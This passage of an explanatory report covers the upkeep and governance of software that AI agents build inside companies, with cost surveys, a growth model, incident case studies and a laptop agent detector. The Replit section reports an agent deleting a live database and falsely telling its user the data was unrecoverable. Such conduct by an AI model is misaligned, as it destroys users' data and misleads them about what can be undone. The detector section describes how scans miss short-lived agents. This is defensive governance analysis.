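| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

Old problems were not rarer, even though developers had had longer to fix them. Perhaps developers remove many problems soon after they appear and rarely return to the rest, although the groups also come from different periods and different versions of the tools.

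Liu and colleagues did not run the same checks on human commits, so these results do not show that AI tools write worse code than people. About 14% of the reported problems in a sample they inspected by hand were false alarms. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about three security problems for every two they fixed.

Duplication is another common complaint. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from agents and humans. Traditional measures of the code differed little, but the agents' changes averaged 0.287 for redundancy, against 0.153 for the humans'. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) tested agents on a series of tasks in real repositories and found that they often rewrote functions that already existed, including some they had written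 themselves. The new code could still pass every test, but someone later has to make the same correction in several places. If the wholesaler's dashboard had three copies of the list of product categories and the finance team renamed two categories, a repair might fix only one copy.

### Does it need more repairs than human code?

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed the lines of code added in 182 repositories over a year to see how long they lasted before somebody changed them. It compares agents' lines with humans' lines using hazard ratios, where 1 means both were equally likely to change at any given moment. The ratio for changes of any kind was 1.11, too close to 1 to rule out chance. For changes that corrected a fault, it was 1.49, so agents' lines were about 50% more likely to be corrected at any given time.

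Some teams have found that agents' code lasts longer than human code, and others have found that it lasts less long. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) investigated why in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or whole pull requests and whether renaming counts as a change.

For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choices changed the size of the difference but not its direction, and the agents' code tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories suggested that people changed its code sooner. Those comparisons treated every line as separate evidence, but one commit often changes many lines in the same repository. Once Rahman and colleagues allowed for that,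 only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference. They also found that Xia and Miller's result on corrections depended on how one sorts changes into corrections and other work. Their own earlier study of the same code, *Will It Survive?* (2026), reached different conclusions depending on whether it weighted lines or pull requests equally.

It is unclear whether agents' code needs more repairs than human code, and the answer would be of limited use for judging internal tools. A line of code can go unchanged because it works well or because nobody maintains it. The analyst's dashboard has not been edited in eight months, so it would count as a success in a survival study, even though its numbers may have been wrong since the spring. The public projects in these studies have maintainers who fix faults and users who report them, while a script that one employee made for her own department may have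 neither.

### What companies report spending on upkeep

Appian, which sells software for automating business processes, commissioned a survey of 200 senior IT leaders and AI decision-makers at large UK businesses in October 2026. Business Quarter's *AI software development creates mounting maintenance costs* (2026) reports that 79% put at least 10% of their innovation budget into developing, integrating, maintaining or repairing isolated applications, and 71% said AI made applications faster to build but slower to put into regular use. Shepherd (2026), in *Vibe-coded software has caused a technical debt explosion*, adds that 96% expected building apps with AI to increase their technical debt. More than half expected deploying, supporting and maintaining these apps to take at least 20% of their innovation budget within two years.

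The 79% includes the cost of developing the applications as well as maintaining them, so it is less alarming than it sounds. A company that spent a tenth of its innovation budget on building useful tools might consider that money well spent. The answers are also managers' estimates, not figures from accounts. Appian promotes building applications on one integrated platform as the remedy, and coined the word "aloneware" for the alternative. The 71% is easier to believe because it fits with the access failures, which suggest that an agent can produce a working page in an afternoon, but somebody then has to arrange sign-in, permissions and a connection to other systems.

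### If software is cheap to rewrite

There is a good argument that much of this debt will not matter for small tools. People worry about complex or duplicated code because somebody will have to read and change it. If an agent can write a new version of the analyst's dashboard in an afternoon, nobody needs to read the old one. When the finance team renames its product categories, an employee can describe the change and have the agent repair or replace the script. A company might then treat small programs as disposable and care only whether they work today.

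The repository studies do not refute this. The Cursor projects used much older tools, and in Liu and colleagues' data, AI commits already removed code smells about as fast as they added them. Agents have become more capable since, so repairing a short script probably takes even less work now. The argument seems right for a script that one person uses to reformat a file and then deletes, and a company would waste money by demanding documentation and a maintenance plan for it.

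The argument is weaker for the clerk's returns page, because the page stores records as well as displaying them. An agent can write new code for it in minutes, but someone has to move the existing returns into the new version and check that "closed" means the same thing in both. The old database, which contains customers' names and addresses, also remains until someone deletes it. The wholesaler may need to keep some of those records and delete others, and someone has to work out which.

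Building apps with AI does not make their access to data easier to manage. A new version of a dashboard needs permission to read the sales database, and the quickest way to provide it is to create another key. The old key keeps working unless someone revokes it. If employees replace their tools more often because it is easy, a company could end up with more forgotten keys than it had when software was expensive.

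Other people's reliance on a tool can be the largest remaining difficulty in replacing it. Fourteen colleagues open the analyst's dashboard, and some may copy its totals into their own spreadsheets. Suppose the new version subtracts returned goods from sales and the old one did not. Both methods are defensible, but a region's figures would drop overnight, and a manager might start looking for a problem that doesn't exist. The old script may be the only record of which method the analyst chose, so discarding it unread could lose that information. Business Quarter makes a related point about apps that rest on undocumented assumptions or knowledge only the original builder had.

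A rewritten program also needs testing again, and the inspection experiments with spreadsheets suggest that one careful reader would miss about a third of its errors. An agent can write tests, but it can only check for correct answers that someone has given it or that it can work out from the data. Someone also has to notice first that a tool needs repair, and nobody at the wholesaler has asked an agent to fix the category totals, because nobody knows they may be wrong.

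The analyst's successor might well have an agent build a new dashboard without learning about the first. It would take her an afternoon, and the wholesaler would then have two jobs reading its sales database every night, two working keys, and two sets of regional totals that may differ.

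## Agents that build and run software on their own, 2025 and 2026

To complete a task, agents often create software that nobody asked for. An employee who wants a chart that stays current may end up with several newly installed packages, an MCP server and a nightly job. She may have clicked "allow" a few times while the agent worked, but she probably couldn't list what it left on her laptop.

Earlier tools were more restricted. A software robot repeats the steps somebody gave it, and a Power App reaches data through connectors, most of which an administrator can block. An agent that can run commands chooses its own steps and can do nearly anything its user's account allows. Canale and Soulis point to a warning in the MCP specification that the tools a server offers amount to arbitrary code execution, meaning that they may run any program.

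Agents also make it worthwhile to build tools that nobody would have built before. Canale and Soulis cite two older experiments on programmers' speed. In one, AI help made experienced developers 19% slower on mature code, and in the other it made programmers 55.8% faster on a well-defined task. Canale and Soulis argue that neither result matters much for shadow IT, where the relevant measure is the effort needed to build a new tool just good enough for the person who wants it. That seems right, since the analyst could spare an afternoon to save her Monday mornings but would hardly have spent weeks learning to program.

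### Tools, their products and what those build in turn

Canale and Soulis divide shadow IT into three orders. First-order shadow IT is a tool that an employee adopts without approval, such as an agent. Second-order shadow IT consists of the scripts, scheduled jobs and MCP servers that the agent creates. If one of these calls a model and acts on the answer, it can create further software, which is third-order.

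The script behind the analyst's dashboard repeats the same steps every night until somebody stops it, and it can't build anything. If she had instead set up a routine in which an agent carried out a written instruction each night, the agent might have detected the unfamiliar names when the finance team renamed two product categories. It might then have written a small program to convert them and saved it for the next run.

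That program could well have kept the totals right, which the fixed script failed to do. But nobody asked for it, and nobody would know how the agent had matched the old categories to the new ones. If someone later deleted the routine, the conversion program might remain.

### A model of how the number of tools grows

Canale and Soulis express the argument as an equation for the number of unapproved items in an organisation from one month to the next:

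X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ)X(t) + ρA(t)

| Symbol | Meaning | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| X(t) | Unapproved items in existence in month t | All of the quantities below |
| A(t) | Employees who use an unapproved agent that month | Offering approved alternatives |
| ρ (rho) | Items each of those employees creates per month with an agent | Limits on what agents may install and reach |
| δ (delta) | Share of items that disappear each month, through removal or abandonment | Finding and removing more items |
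| φ (phi) | Share of items that can themselves act through a model | A policy on automations |
| σ (sigma) | New items that each of those creates per month with no person involved | Limits on what agents may install and reach |

σφ is the average number of new items each existing item creates per month. Canale and Soulis set ρ at 0.5, so each user creates an item every two months, and they compare δ values of 0.05 and 0.15. Their results imply a σφ of 0.10, which would be the case if, for example, one item in five could act through a model and each of those created a new item every two months.

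Suppose the wholesaler has 200 employees, who all use unapproved agents, and 1,000 unapproved items. If δ is 0.05, 50 items disappear during the month. Existing items create 100 more and employees create another 100, so the month ends with 1,150. If δ is 0.15, 150 items disappear and, with the same additions, the month ends with 1,050.

These two cases look similar after one month but diverge over time. With the lower removal rate, existing items create new ones faster than items disappear, so the total would grow by 5% a month, doubling in about 14 months, even if employees stopped building. While employees are still building, it grows faster, as in the 15% rise from 1,000 to 1,150.

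With the higher removal rate, the total levels off when monthly losses equal monthly additions. If everyone uses an agent, this happens at ρ / (δ − σφ) = 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 items per employee. The wholesaler would then have 2,000 items, with 300 disappearing and 300 appearing each month.

The next table starts from zero items and assumes, for simplicity, that every employee uses an unapproved agent from the first month. Canale and Soulis assume that adoption rises gradually to about 70% after a year, so their early totals are lower.

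| Time | Items per employee, δ = 0.05 | Items per employee, δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 years | 22.3 | 7.1 |
| 3 years | 47.9 | 8.4 |
| 5 years | 176.8 | 9.5 |

Even the controlled case leaves many more unapproved items than organisations had before agents. In Canale and Soulis's example, ordinary shadow IT settles at about one item per employee, because employees acquire tools more slowly than they can build them with agents. To return to that level through removal alone, the organisation would have to remove 60% of its unapproved items every month. Canale and Soulis conclude that organisations need to slow the creation of new items as well as remove existing ones.

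### How far to trust the model

Canale and Soulis invented the values to show how the equation behaves, and they do not claim that any organisation is in the runaway case. The results are very sensitive to those values. If σφ is 0.10, a δ of 0.15 leads to 10 items per employee, 0.11 leads to 50, and 0.09 leads to growth without limit. Nobody could estimate the removal rate of hidden software precisely enough to distinguish the last two cases.

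The prediction of exponential growth depends on σ, the rate at which agent-built items create further items without a person involved. It is the least certain value, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of it. Many scheduled agents presumably write a report or send a message and leave no new software behind, so σ could be close to zero. An agent that maintains code every night might have a much higher rate. To measure σ, a company would have to follow a set of scheduled agents for several months and count the lasting programs that each one created without being asked.

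The equation is also linear, so nothing in it slows growth as the total rises. In the low-removal case, it gives an implausible 177 unapproved items per employee after five years. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that limited attention, computing budgets and a shortage of useful tasks would stop the growth earlier.

Some of the model's other simplifications make it too optimistic. In the model, the organisation removes a constant share of items, however many there are. But a security team that can deal with 100 items a month removes 10% of a stock of 1,000 and only 1% of a stock of 10,000. The model also counts abandoned items as gone. That may be true in practice for a program its builder no longer opens, but an abandoned scheduled job keeps running and its key keeps working.

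The model leaves out the analyst because A(t) includes only users of unapproved agents, and hers was approved. Under this equation, if a company moved all its employees to an approved agent and δ was greater than σφ, A(t) would shrink towards zero even if employees kept building unregistered dashboards with the new agent. It would be better to count everyone who uses an agent to build software outside central IT's oversight. With that change, offering an approved agent might not lower A(t) and could even raise it.

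The strongest part of the argument doesn't depend on σ. If employees create tools ten times as fast and the organisation removes the same share as before, it ends up with ten times as many tools, even if no tool ever builds another. The real multiple is unknown, but some increase is likely because small tools now take so little effort to build.

### What the adoption figures show

The available figures show that agents are spreading quickly, especially among programmers, but they do not cover the unapproved software that agents build inside companies, such as a script in an analyst's folder. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 128,018 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which estimated that 22% to 29% used coding agents.

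Another study they cite looked at 177,436 tools for agents created between November 2024 and February 2026. The share of use going to "action" tools, which change something instead of only reading or analysing it, rose from 27% to 65%. This is good evidence that people are letting agents do more, but it doesn't show that software built by agents is creating more software, since an agent can send an email or update a customer record without creating any. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools, so the trend may not hold in a sales or finance department.

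Several of the other figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. GitHub reported that the coding agent it sells had created more than a million pull requests in its first five months. The security vendor that counted MCP servers in developer environments also found that 43% ran at least two AI coding environments. Both counts are probably accurate, because the companies could observe the activity directly, but they mostly describe professional developers.

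In a 2026 McKinsey survey, almost one in three respondents worked for an organisation that had decided against buying software because coding agents let it build its own version, according to a trade press report that Canale and Soulis cite. The organisations presumably made these decisions openly, so the software may be business-managed or belong to central IT. Either way, someone has to maintain it, and a company that stops buying a product loses the vendor that used to fix it.

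IBM, which sells security services, reported in 2025 that one in five of the breached organisations it studied had a breach involving unapproved AI, or "shadow AI". It also found that breaches cost $670,000 more on average where shadow AI was common. IBM studied only organisations that had suffered breaches, so its figures can't show how likely shadow AI is to cause one. Weak security in general may explain part of the extra cost, and the figures cover chatbots as well as agents.

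Individual incidents show more clearly which controls fail. The incidents at Replit, Vercel and Binance depended on what a tool could access, and none required software that had built more software.

### Replit, July 2025: an agent with access to live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, spent several days building a web app with the agent on Replit, a platform that turns descriptions into hosted apps. The agent deleted the app's database of executive contacts. Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit and used its built-in database, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post that quotes Fast Company's interview with Replit's chief executive.

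Lemkin had chosen the tool himself for his own project, with no central IT department to bypass, so this was not shadow IT. The missing control was a separation between the development copy of the system, used for experiments, and the production copy, which holds live data. With that separation, an agent working on the app could have wiped only test records.

In a public post that NDTV quoted, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's new safeguards included automatic separation of development and production databases, improved restoration of earlier versions, and a planning-only mode for the agent. Separate databases protect a user even when the agent misunderstands or ignores an instruction.

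The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by returning to an earlier version. It was wrong, and he got the data back. (Fortune says Lemkin recovered it manually, while the Fast Company account credits Replit.) Someone with less experience might have believed the agent and given up. A company should therefore have a way to restore data that doesn't depend on the agent's account of what happened, and should test it before it is needed.

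The wholesaler's dashboard carries less of this risk if its key can only read orders. If the analyst pasted in a key that can also change or delete orders, her agent had the same power over the sales database as Lemkin's agent had over his contacts.

### Vercel, April 2026: one employee's grant of access

Vercel hosts websites and apps for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had entered some of its internal systems and read data belonging to a limited group of customers. According to its security bulletin (Vercel, 2026), the breach began at Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool a Vercel employee had used.

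The tool was an online office suite in which agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets. It could also act in a user's other applications through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service access to their account at another without sharing the password. The service receives a token, a string of characters that works as a key, and anyone who steals the token may get the same access.

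Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee signed up for the company's suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. An intruder got into Context.ai's servers in March and probably copied some users' tokens. Context.ai detected the intrusion, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the product down. It learned about the tokens only in April, partly from information Vercel supplied.

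By then an intruder had used the access to take over the employee's Google account at Vercel, and from there reached the employee's Vercel account and some of the company's internal systems. The intruder read customers' environment variables, the settings an app loads when it runs, which often include database passwords and access keys. Vercel closed the incident in October.

Vercel itself had apparently never approved the tool. Context.ai says Vercel was not a customer, so presumably Vercel reviewed no contract and Context.ai had no contractual duty to warn Vercel. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* calls this a "definition gap" rather than a purchasing gap. A company that reviews its vendors will miss a service that an employee signed up for alone with a few clicks, even though the service may have more access to company data than many vendors.

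The most important control was a limit on the permissions employees could grant to outside apps. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the broad permissions. Context.ai has an interest in saying this, since the tokens leaked from its servers, but both companies' accounts can be true. A stricter setting would have refused the request or sent it to an administrator, even if the employee knew of no policy on AI tools.

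A second weakness made the damage worse: customers had to mark variables as "sensitive" themselves, much as developers of Power Apps portals once had to switch on table permissions. Vercel stored marked variables in a way that prevents anyone from reading them back, so the intruder could read only the unmarked ones. Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults. It also warned customers that deleting a project would not disable the keys stored in it.

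### Binance, October 2026: the company's own tool

Approving the Context.ai suite, or replacing it with an approved product, would have solved part of Vercel's problem. But approval is not enough, as the theft at Binance shows. The cryptocurrency exchange lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026 in an attack that went partly through one of its own AI tools.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. A fuller report followed on 3 November. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September they infected a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview.

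On 20 October, the attackers used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty several of the exchange's wallets. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

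Landymore (2026) reports in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* that the engineer in June was trying to install an AI coding tool when he clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of a common programming tool. Faulty AI-written code was not the cause in that account. The article is wrong to emphasize the AI coding tool, because the same thing could have happened while he was installing almost anything.

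Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gives a better explanation in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argues that only the use of the victim's own AI was new, and that the other steps, which included reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, were familiar and needed no model. Segal was commenting from outside and sells a security product, but his reading fits the sequence of events that Binance published.

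An approval process usually checks the supplier, the contract and what happens to company data. Those checks don't stop an attacker who has taken over an employee's computer from using the agent on it. The damage depends on what the agent can reach without a further check by a person or another system. An approved agent that can connect to colleagues' computers may then be more dangerous than an unapproved one that can only edit files in one folder.

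Approval can help after an attack, and one theft doesn't show that approved tools are as risky as hidden ones. Binance knew the tool was its own and could tell when it had been misused. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers. It could withdraw only the credentials it knew about. If an agent had also set up an unregistered job with its own key for one of those engineers, that key might still work.

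Segal also points out that an employee whose computer is infected during a job interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. He has no information that this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. The NCSC's no-blame approach to shadow IT would extend the same promise to an employee whose unapproved agent has deleted something.

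## Finding and registering agent-built software

A promise not to punish anyone helps only if people remember they have something to report. The wholesaler's sales analyst has moved to purchasing and may no longer think about her dashboard. In *Security Governance at the Speed of Vibe Coding*, Zeltser doubts that employees will register their own apps and recommends finding them automatically. The article cites a 2026 report in which 60% of respondents had built software outside IT's oversight in the past year. The report is by Retool, which sells a platform for building internal tools.

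Central IT has several places to look, and the dashboard would show up in only some of them.

| Where to look | What central IT can see there | What it misses | What the dashboard leaves there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | Installed tools, running programs, scheduled jobs, settings files | Anything that runs in the cloud or on private devices | The agent, the script and its key; the nightly job, if it runs there |
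| Network traffic | Outside services that company computers contact | The program behind each contact; laptops on other networks | Visits to the hosting company |
| Sign-in and access logs | Who or what signed in, and what access staff granted to outside services | Accounts that staff opened with a private email address | The same key reading orders at two every morning |
| Code repositories | Shared code, agents' settings files, marks that AI tools leave on changes | Code that nobody saved there | Nothing |
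| Cloud bills and expense claims | Paid hosting, servers and model use | Free plans | Nothing, if the hosting is free |
| Platform administration pages | Software built under the company's account | Personal accounts and other platforms | Nothing, if she published from a personal account |
| Searches of the public web | Pages open to strangers | Pages that no search engine has found; jobs and keys | Possibly the page of charts |

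The database log is probably the best place to start. The dashboard cannot work without reading orders, so the key appears in the log every night, whether the job runs on the laptop or in the cloud. An administrator could look up who received the key, ask her what it is for, and find the script and the web page that way. This is harder if several programs share the key, because the log can't show which one made a request.

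Network monitoring usually works by matching traffic against a catalogue of known services, which limits what it can find. Canale and Soulis describe a Microsoft product whose catalogue lists more than 31,000 apps but which, according to Microsoft, "can't discover apps that aren't in the catalog". Even when monitoring recognises a service, someone reading the results cannot tell whether an approved program or an unapproved script contacted it.

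### A detector for agents on laptops

Canale and Soulis also built a program, Agent Detector, that looks for agents on Windows laptops. Every hour it lists the running programs and their network connections, and identifies programs connected to a language model. It then checks whether any of these programs has started a command shell, a program that carries out typed commands. A program that does both is probably an agent. The scan takes about 0.15 seconds and also covers installed software, settings files and Windows' records of what has run recently.

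The detector uses a catalogue of 39 signatures for known tools, such as Claude Code and Cursor, and 184 entries for services that let a program reach a model. The service entries matter most for home-made agents. On the same laptop, Claude Code left six kinds of evidence, including an editor extension, settings folders and a project history, while a short Python script that behaved like an agent left only its connection to the model and the shell it had started.

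Canale and Soulis wrote 12 synthetic agents for their experiment. Most sent harmless commands to a shell and kept a connection to a real model service, which refused their requests because the key was invalid. The researchers also added three AI components that were not agents, such as an MCP server running alone, and nine harmless workloads. Five of these workloads were ordinary programming tasks, such as installing a package. Three were copies of agent scripts that contacted an ordinary web service instead of a model, and one was a script that had inherited a setting meant for AI tools.

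The evaluation compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods on one laptop. Every test ran five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights. The table gives the results for ordinary user rights, counting a detection if it occurred in most of the five runs.

| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | AI components found, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
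| Match the names of known programs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag a scripting program that has an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Flag any program that has an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Name matching found none of the synthetic agents because they were not products and had no names to match. With administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents and again flagged no harmless workloads.

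Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the perfect score overstates their detector's accuracy. Two of the agents turned up in only three of the five runs. Earlier versions had flagged one harmless workload and missed four agents, and they corrected those faults before the final runs, so these cases no longer test the detector fairly. The test also included only nine harmless workloads. Even if these were a random sample of what runs on office laptops, no false alarms among nine would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about a third.

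The detector reported all nine AI tools or leftovers on the first author's working laptop as expected. But with an earlier version of its catalogue, it had reported traces of a GitHub tool that was not installed, because another GitHub product had begun to use the same settings folder. A company that uses such a detector has to keep updating the catalogue, as it would update antivirus software.

### Why rules based on behaviour flag ordinary scripts

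The two behavioural rules flagged all three copied scripts and the package installation. An installer downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs set-up commands in a shell, and an agent appears to do the same when observed from outside. On the researchers' laptop, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows program that displays the desktop.

Canale and Soulis call a harmless program that behaves exactly like an agent its "behavioural twin". A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin. Agent Detector could tell them apart because it also checked which service each program was connected to.

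The argument applies only to programs that the detector cannot tell apart. A rule that measured timing might recognise a model sending its answer piece by piece, and Canale and Soulis leave that possibility open. But their simple rules would have interrupted people with warnings for installing a package, and staff would soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

### Why a scan can miss a working agent

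Most of the synthetic agents were easy to detect because they stayed connected. To test a more realistic pattern, Canale and Soulis ran an agent that called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. They scanned it 40 times at random moments. The agent was connected during 18 of the scans, and the detector reported it in 15 of the 40 (38%). With so few scans, the true rate could plausibly be from 23% to 54%.

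That rate applies only while the agent is working. If an agent with this pattern works for ten minutes a day, there is a one-in-six chance that an hourly scan falls within those ten minutes. Combined with the rate above, this gives about a 6% chance of seeing the agent on a given day. Over 20 working days, the chance of seeing it at least once rises to about 72%, provided the timing varies from day to day.

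Scans that run at fixed times can repeatedly miss a scheduled job. If an agent runs from 2:00 to 2:10 every night, a scan that always starts at half past the hour will never catch it. Something similar happened in the main experiment, where the scans and the agent both ran on regular schedules. The detector caught the intermittent agent in three of the five runs with ordinary rights and in none with administrator rights, only because the last scan started at slightly different times, about a second apart. Starting scans at random times would help.

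The detector can also lose track of long connections. Many model services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector needs the name that the laptop looked up before it connected. Windows keeps that name for only a few minutes. In a test of 12 agents that stayed connected for six minutes, the detector could no longer identify any of the connections after 295 seconds. The problem does not affect services with their own reserved addresses, such as Anthropic's.

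The detector also missed all three agents in a separate test of its limits. One ran too briefly, a second used a service missing from the catalogue, and the third ran in a part of the laptop that the scan cannot read. A continuous record of program starts and connections would catch more of the short-lived agents, but it would also collect much more data, and Canale and Soulis did not test one. They also don't know how common hidden agents are in real companies, and propose a trial on a group of employees' laptops to find out.

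### Finding an agent is not finding what it built

Even a perfect detector of agents would miss the analyst's dashboard. The wholesaler approved her agent, so finding it would not cause concern. The nightly script connects to the sales database and the hosting company but never to a model, so a detector that looks for connections to models would not find it.

Agent Detector finds some of what agents leave behind, since it reports MCP servers and links them to the agent that started them. Central IT has to find the rest by checking scheduled jobs, database logs and the lists that platforms provide. A list of agents still helps central IT decide where to begin. If a scan finds agents on 40 of the wholesaler's laptops, central IT can check those users' scheduled jobs and keys first, and ask the users what they have built.

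*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that finds unregistered AI systems by scanning the logs engineers already keep to monitor AI applications, then registers those systems automatically. This could work well for a software team whose applications send detailed logs to a monitoring service. It would not find the dashboard, which uses no model and sends no such logs.

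### Telling staff instead of blocking them

Scanning every laptop also monitors the people who use them. Agent Detector does not read prompts, conversations or file contents, and it records that an access key exists but not the key itself. However, Canale and Soulis point out that an hourly record of active agents shows when somebody worked with them. The company therefore has to decide how long to keep the results and who may search them.

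Canale and Soulis expect most employers to rely on their legitimate interest in securing their systems as the legal basis under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Consent would be a poor basis because employees can rarely refuse freely. Canale and Soulis also advise employers to assume they need a formal assessment of the effects on privacy. In France, an employer must tell staff about a monitoring device before using it, and a company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council.

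When the detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window that lists the tools it found and links to the company's AI policy. The user has to tick a box to close the window, which returns after every hourly scan for as long as the agent remains. The detector doesn't block anything. By contrast, Canale and Soulis quote Microsoft's deployment guidance for its own discovery of agents on laptops, which states that "end users are not notified or affected".

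Canale and Soulis argue that blocking agents too early drives people to private devices, where the company sees even less, and that most users mean well and may not know a policy exists. Both points are plausible, but the researchers did not test how employees respond to the notice. Employees who see the window every hour might learn to tick the box without reading. A message about a specific danger might work better than a link to a policy, since finance executives in Germany and Italy were less willing to install a forbidden tool after reading that it had caused data breaches.

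The window would also be a good place to ask which programs the agent has built that are still running, since the scan mostly cannot detect them. But informing people first is sometimes too slow. If a program is sending customer records to an unknown server, central IT should stop it and explain afterwards.

### What a usable register entry contains

Once somebody has found the dashboard, its register entry should let a stranger understand it, judge its risk and switch it off. Zeltser suggests recording what data each tool can access, where it runs, what permissions it has, who owns it, who built it and when it was last updated. The dashboard's entry needs a few more fields.

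| Field | Entry for the dashboard | Who or what can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and number | Regional sales dashboard, 0412 | Register |
| Purpose | Shows weekly orders by region | Owner |
| Owner and deputy | Two named people in sales | Owner, with the deputy's agreement |
| Builder | The analyst, and the agent she used | Platform |
| Code | Where the current version is stored | Platform |
| Place and schedule | Which computer or service runs it; daily at 02:00 | Platform |
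| Data in and out | Reads orders; sends regional totals to the hosting company | Database log and platform |
| Access it uses | The key's reference number, rights and expiry date | System that issues keys |
| Users | 14 colleagues; anyone with the address can open it | Platform |
| Connections | Needs finance's product categories; some users may copy totals into spreadsheets | Owner |
| Use of a model | None; it repeats fixed steps | Platform, with a check by the owner |
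| Risk class | Low, medium or high, with the reason | Owner proposes, central IT confirms |
| Dates | Created, last changed, last run, next review | Platform |

The access field should contain a reference number and never the key itself, or the register would become a list of passwords. BaFin's minimum list for German banks lacked this field. With the connections field, the finance team could have looked up which tools used the old names when it renamed two product categories in the spring.

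An employee who built a tool in an afternoon would probably not register it if she had to fill in all 13 fields. AIB Capital Markets managed with an 18-item form, but it had project staff and workshops to help, and it registered only critical applications. The builder of a small tool should only have to write one sentence about its purpose, name two people, and answer a few questions about who relies on it, since software can fill in most of the rest.

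### How software could write the entry

These facts are easiest to record when the agent creates the tool. Suppose the wholesaler provided a company service for hosting pages and running scheduled jobs, and the analyst's agent had to use it. When the agent asked for a nightly job, the service would create a draft entry with the job's schedule, its code and the name of the person who had signed in. The analyst would then add the purpose and the deputy. The service would issue a key for the sales database only after the analyst had done this, and the key would be limited to reading orders and tied to the entry's number.

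An agent could draft the registry entry for a script it wrote, but it is safer to take the schedule and access rights from system records. An agent may leave out details or get them wrong, as Replit's agent did when it told Jason Lemkin that his data could not be recovered. The service that runs the script needs its schedule to start it, and the system that issued the script's key records the key's rights. The agent is more useful for drafting a description of what the script does, which its user can then correct.

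If registering an app takes two minutes and is the only way to get a working database key, employees have little reason to avoid it. Zeltser similarly notes that the company controls access even when it doesn't control where an app runs, and recommends giving each app access only to the data it needs. But people could still copy old keys from one script to another, so central IT would need to check the database log for keys without a registry entry.

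Entries also need updating after they are created. The service could update the date of the last run every night and reopen the entry whenever somebody changes the code or asks for more access. The personnel system could alert central IT when an owner changes jobs. In the analyst's case, this would have alerted central IT to the dashboard on the day she moved to purchasing.

### Separate identities for agents and their programs

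People often let agents log in as them. If an analyst does this, the log shows that she read the orders, even if her agent or a script did. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that each agent needs its own identifier, login and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. Central IT could then switch off the agent's access without locking out the analyst.

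According to NIST, agents on laptops are hard to find and register because they often run under the user's own account, rely on long-lasting keys in local files and may never appear in a central list.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST might test existing standards for identifying and authorizing agents. OAuth could give an agent limited access on behalf of a user. SPIFFE issues identities to running programs, so it could also cover a script that an agent wrote. SCIM could create, update and revoke these identities across many systems at once.

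The paper leaves several difficult questions open, including whether an agent's identity should last or expire with each task, and how to limit permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. Permissions are much easier to limit for the dashboard's script, which reads the same orders every night. If the script had a separate identity from the agent that wrote it, central IT could grant it much narrower access. If it inherited the agent's identity, the log would again record both programs under one identity.

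NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the paper, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, but companies don't yet have a finished guide to the subject. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), offers a summary of the responses and an online resource hub, and the centre is still asking for comments. The page uses "SI" to mean super intelligence.

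*NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026) reports that 1Password, which sells password management, is developing a design for agent identities that should work with customers' existing systems. The paper treats identity as several problems, including how to enrol an agent and how to verify it. This is a company's account of work in progress, so it does not show how well the design works.

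Microsoft Defender, a security product, already counts agents on laptops. According to its documentation, which Canale and Soulis cite, each kind of agent a person runs on a particular machine counts as one. This definition works for an inventory of tools but is too coarse for an inventory of what the tools produce. If the analyst's agent set up five nightly jobs, the count would still be one.

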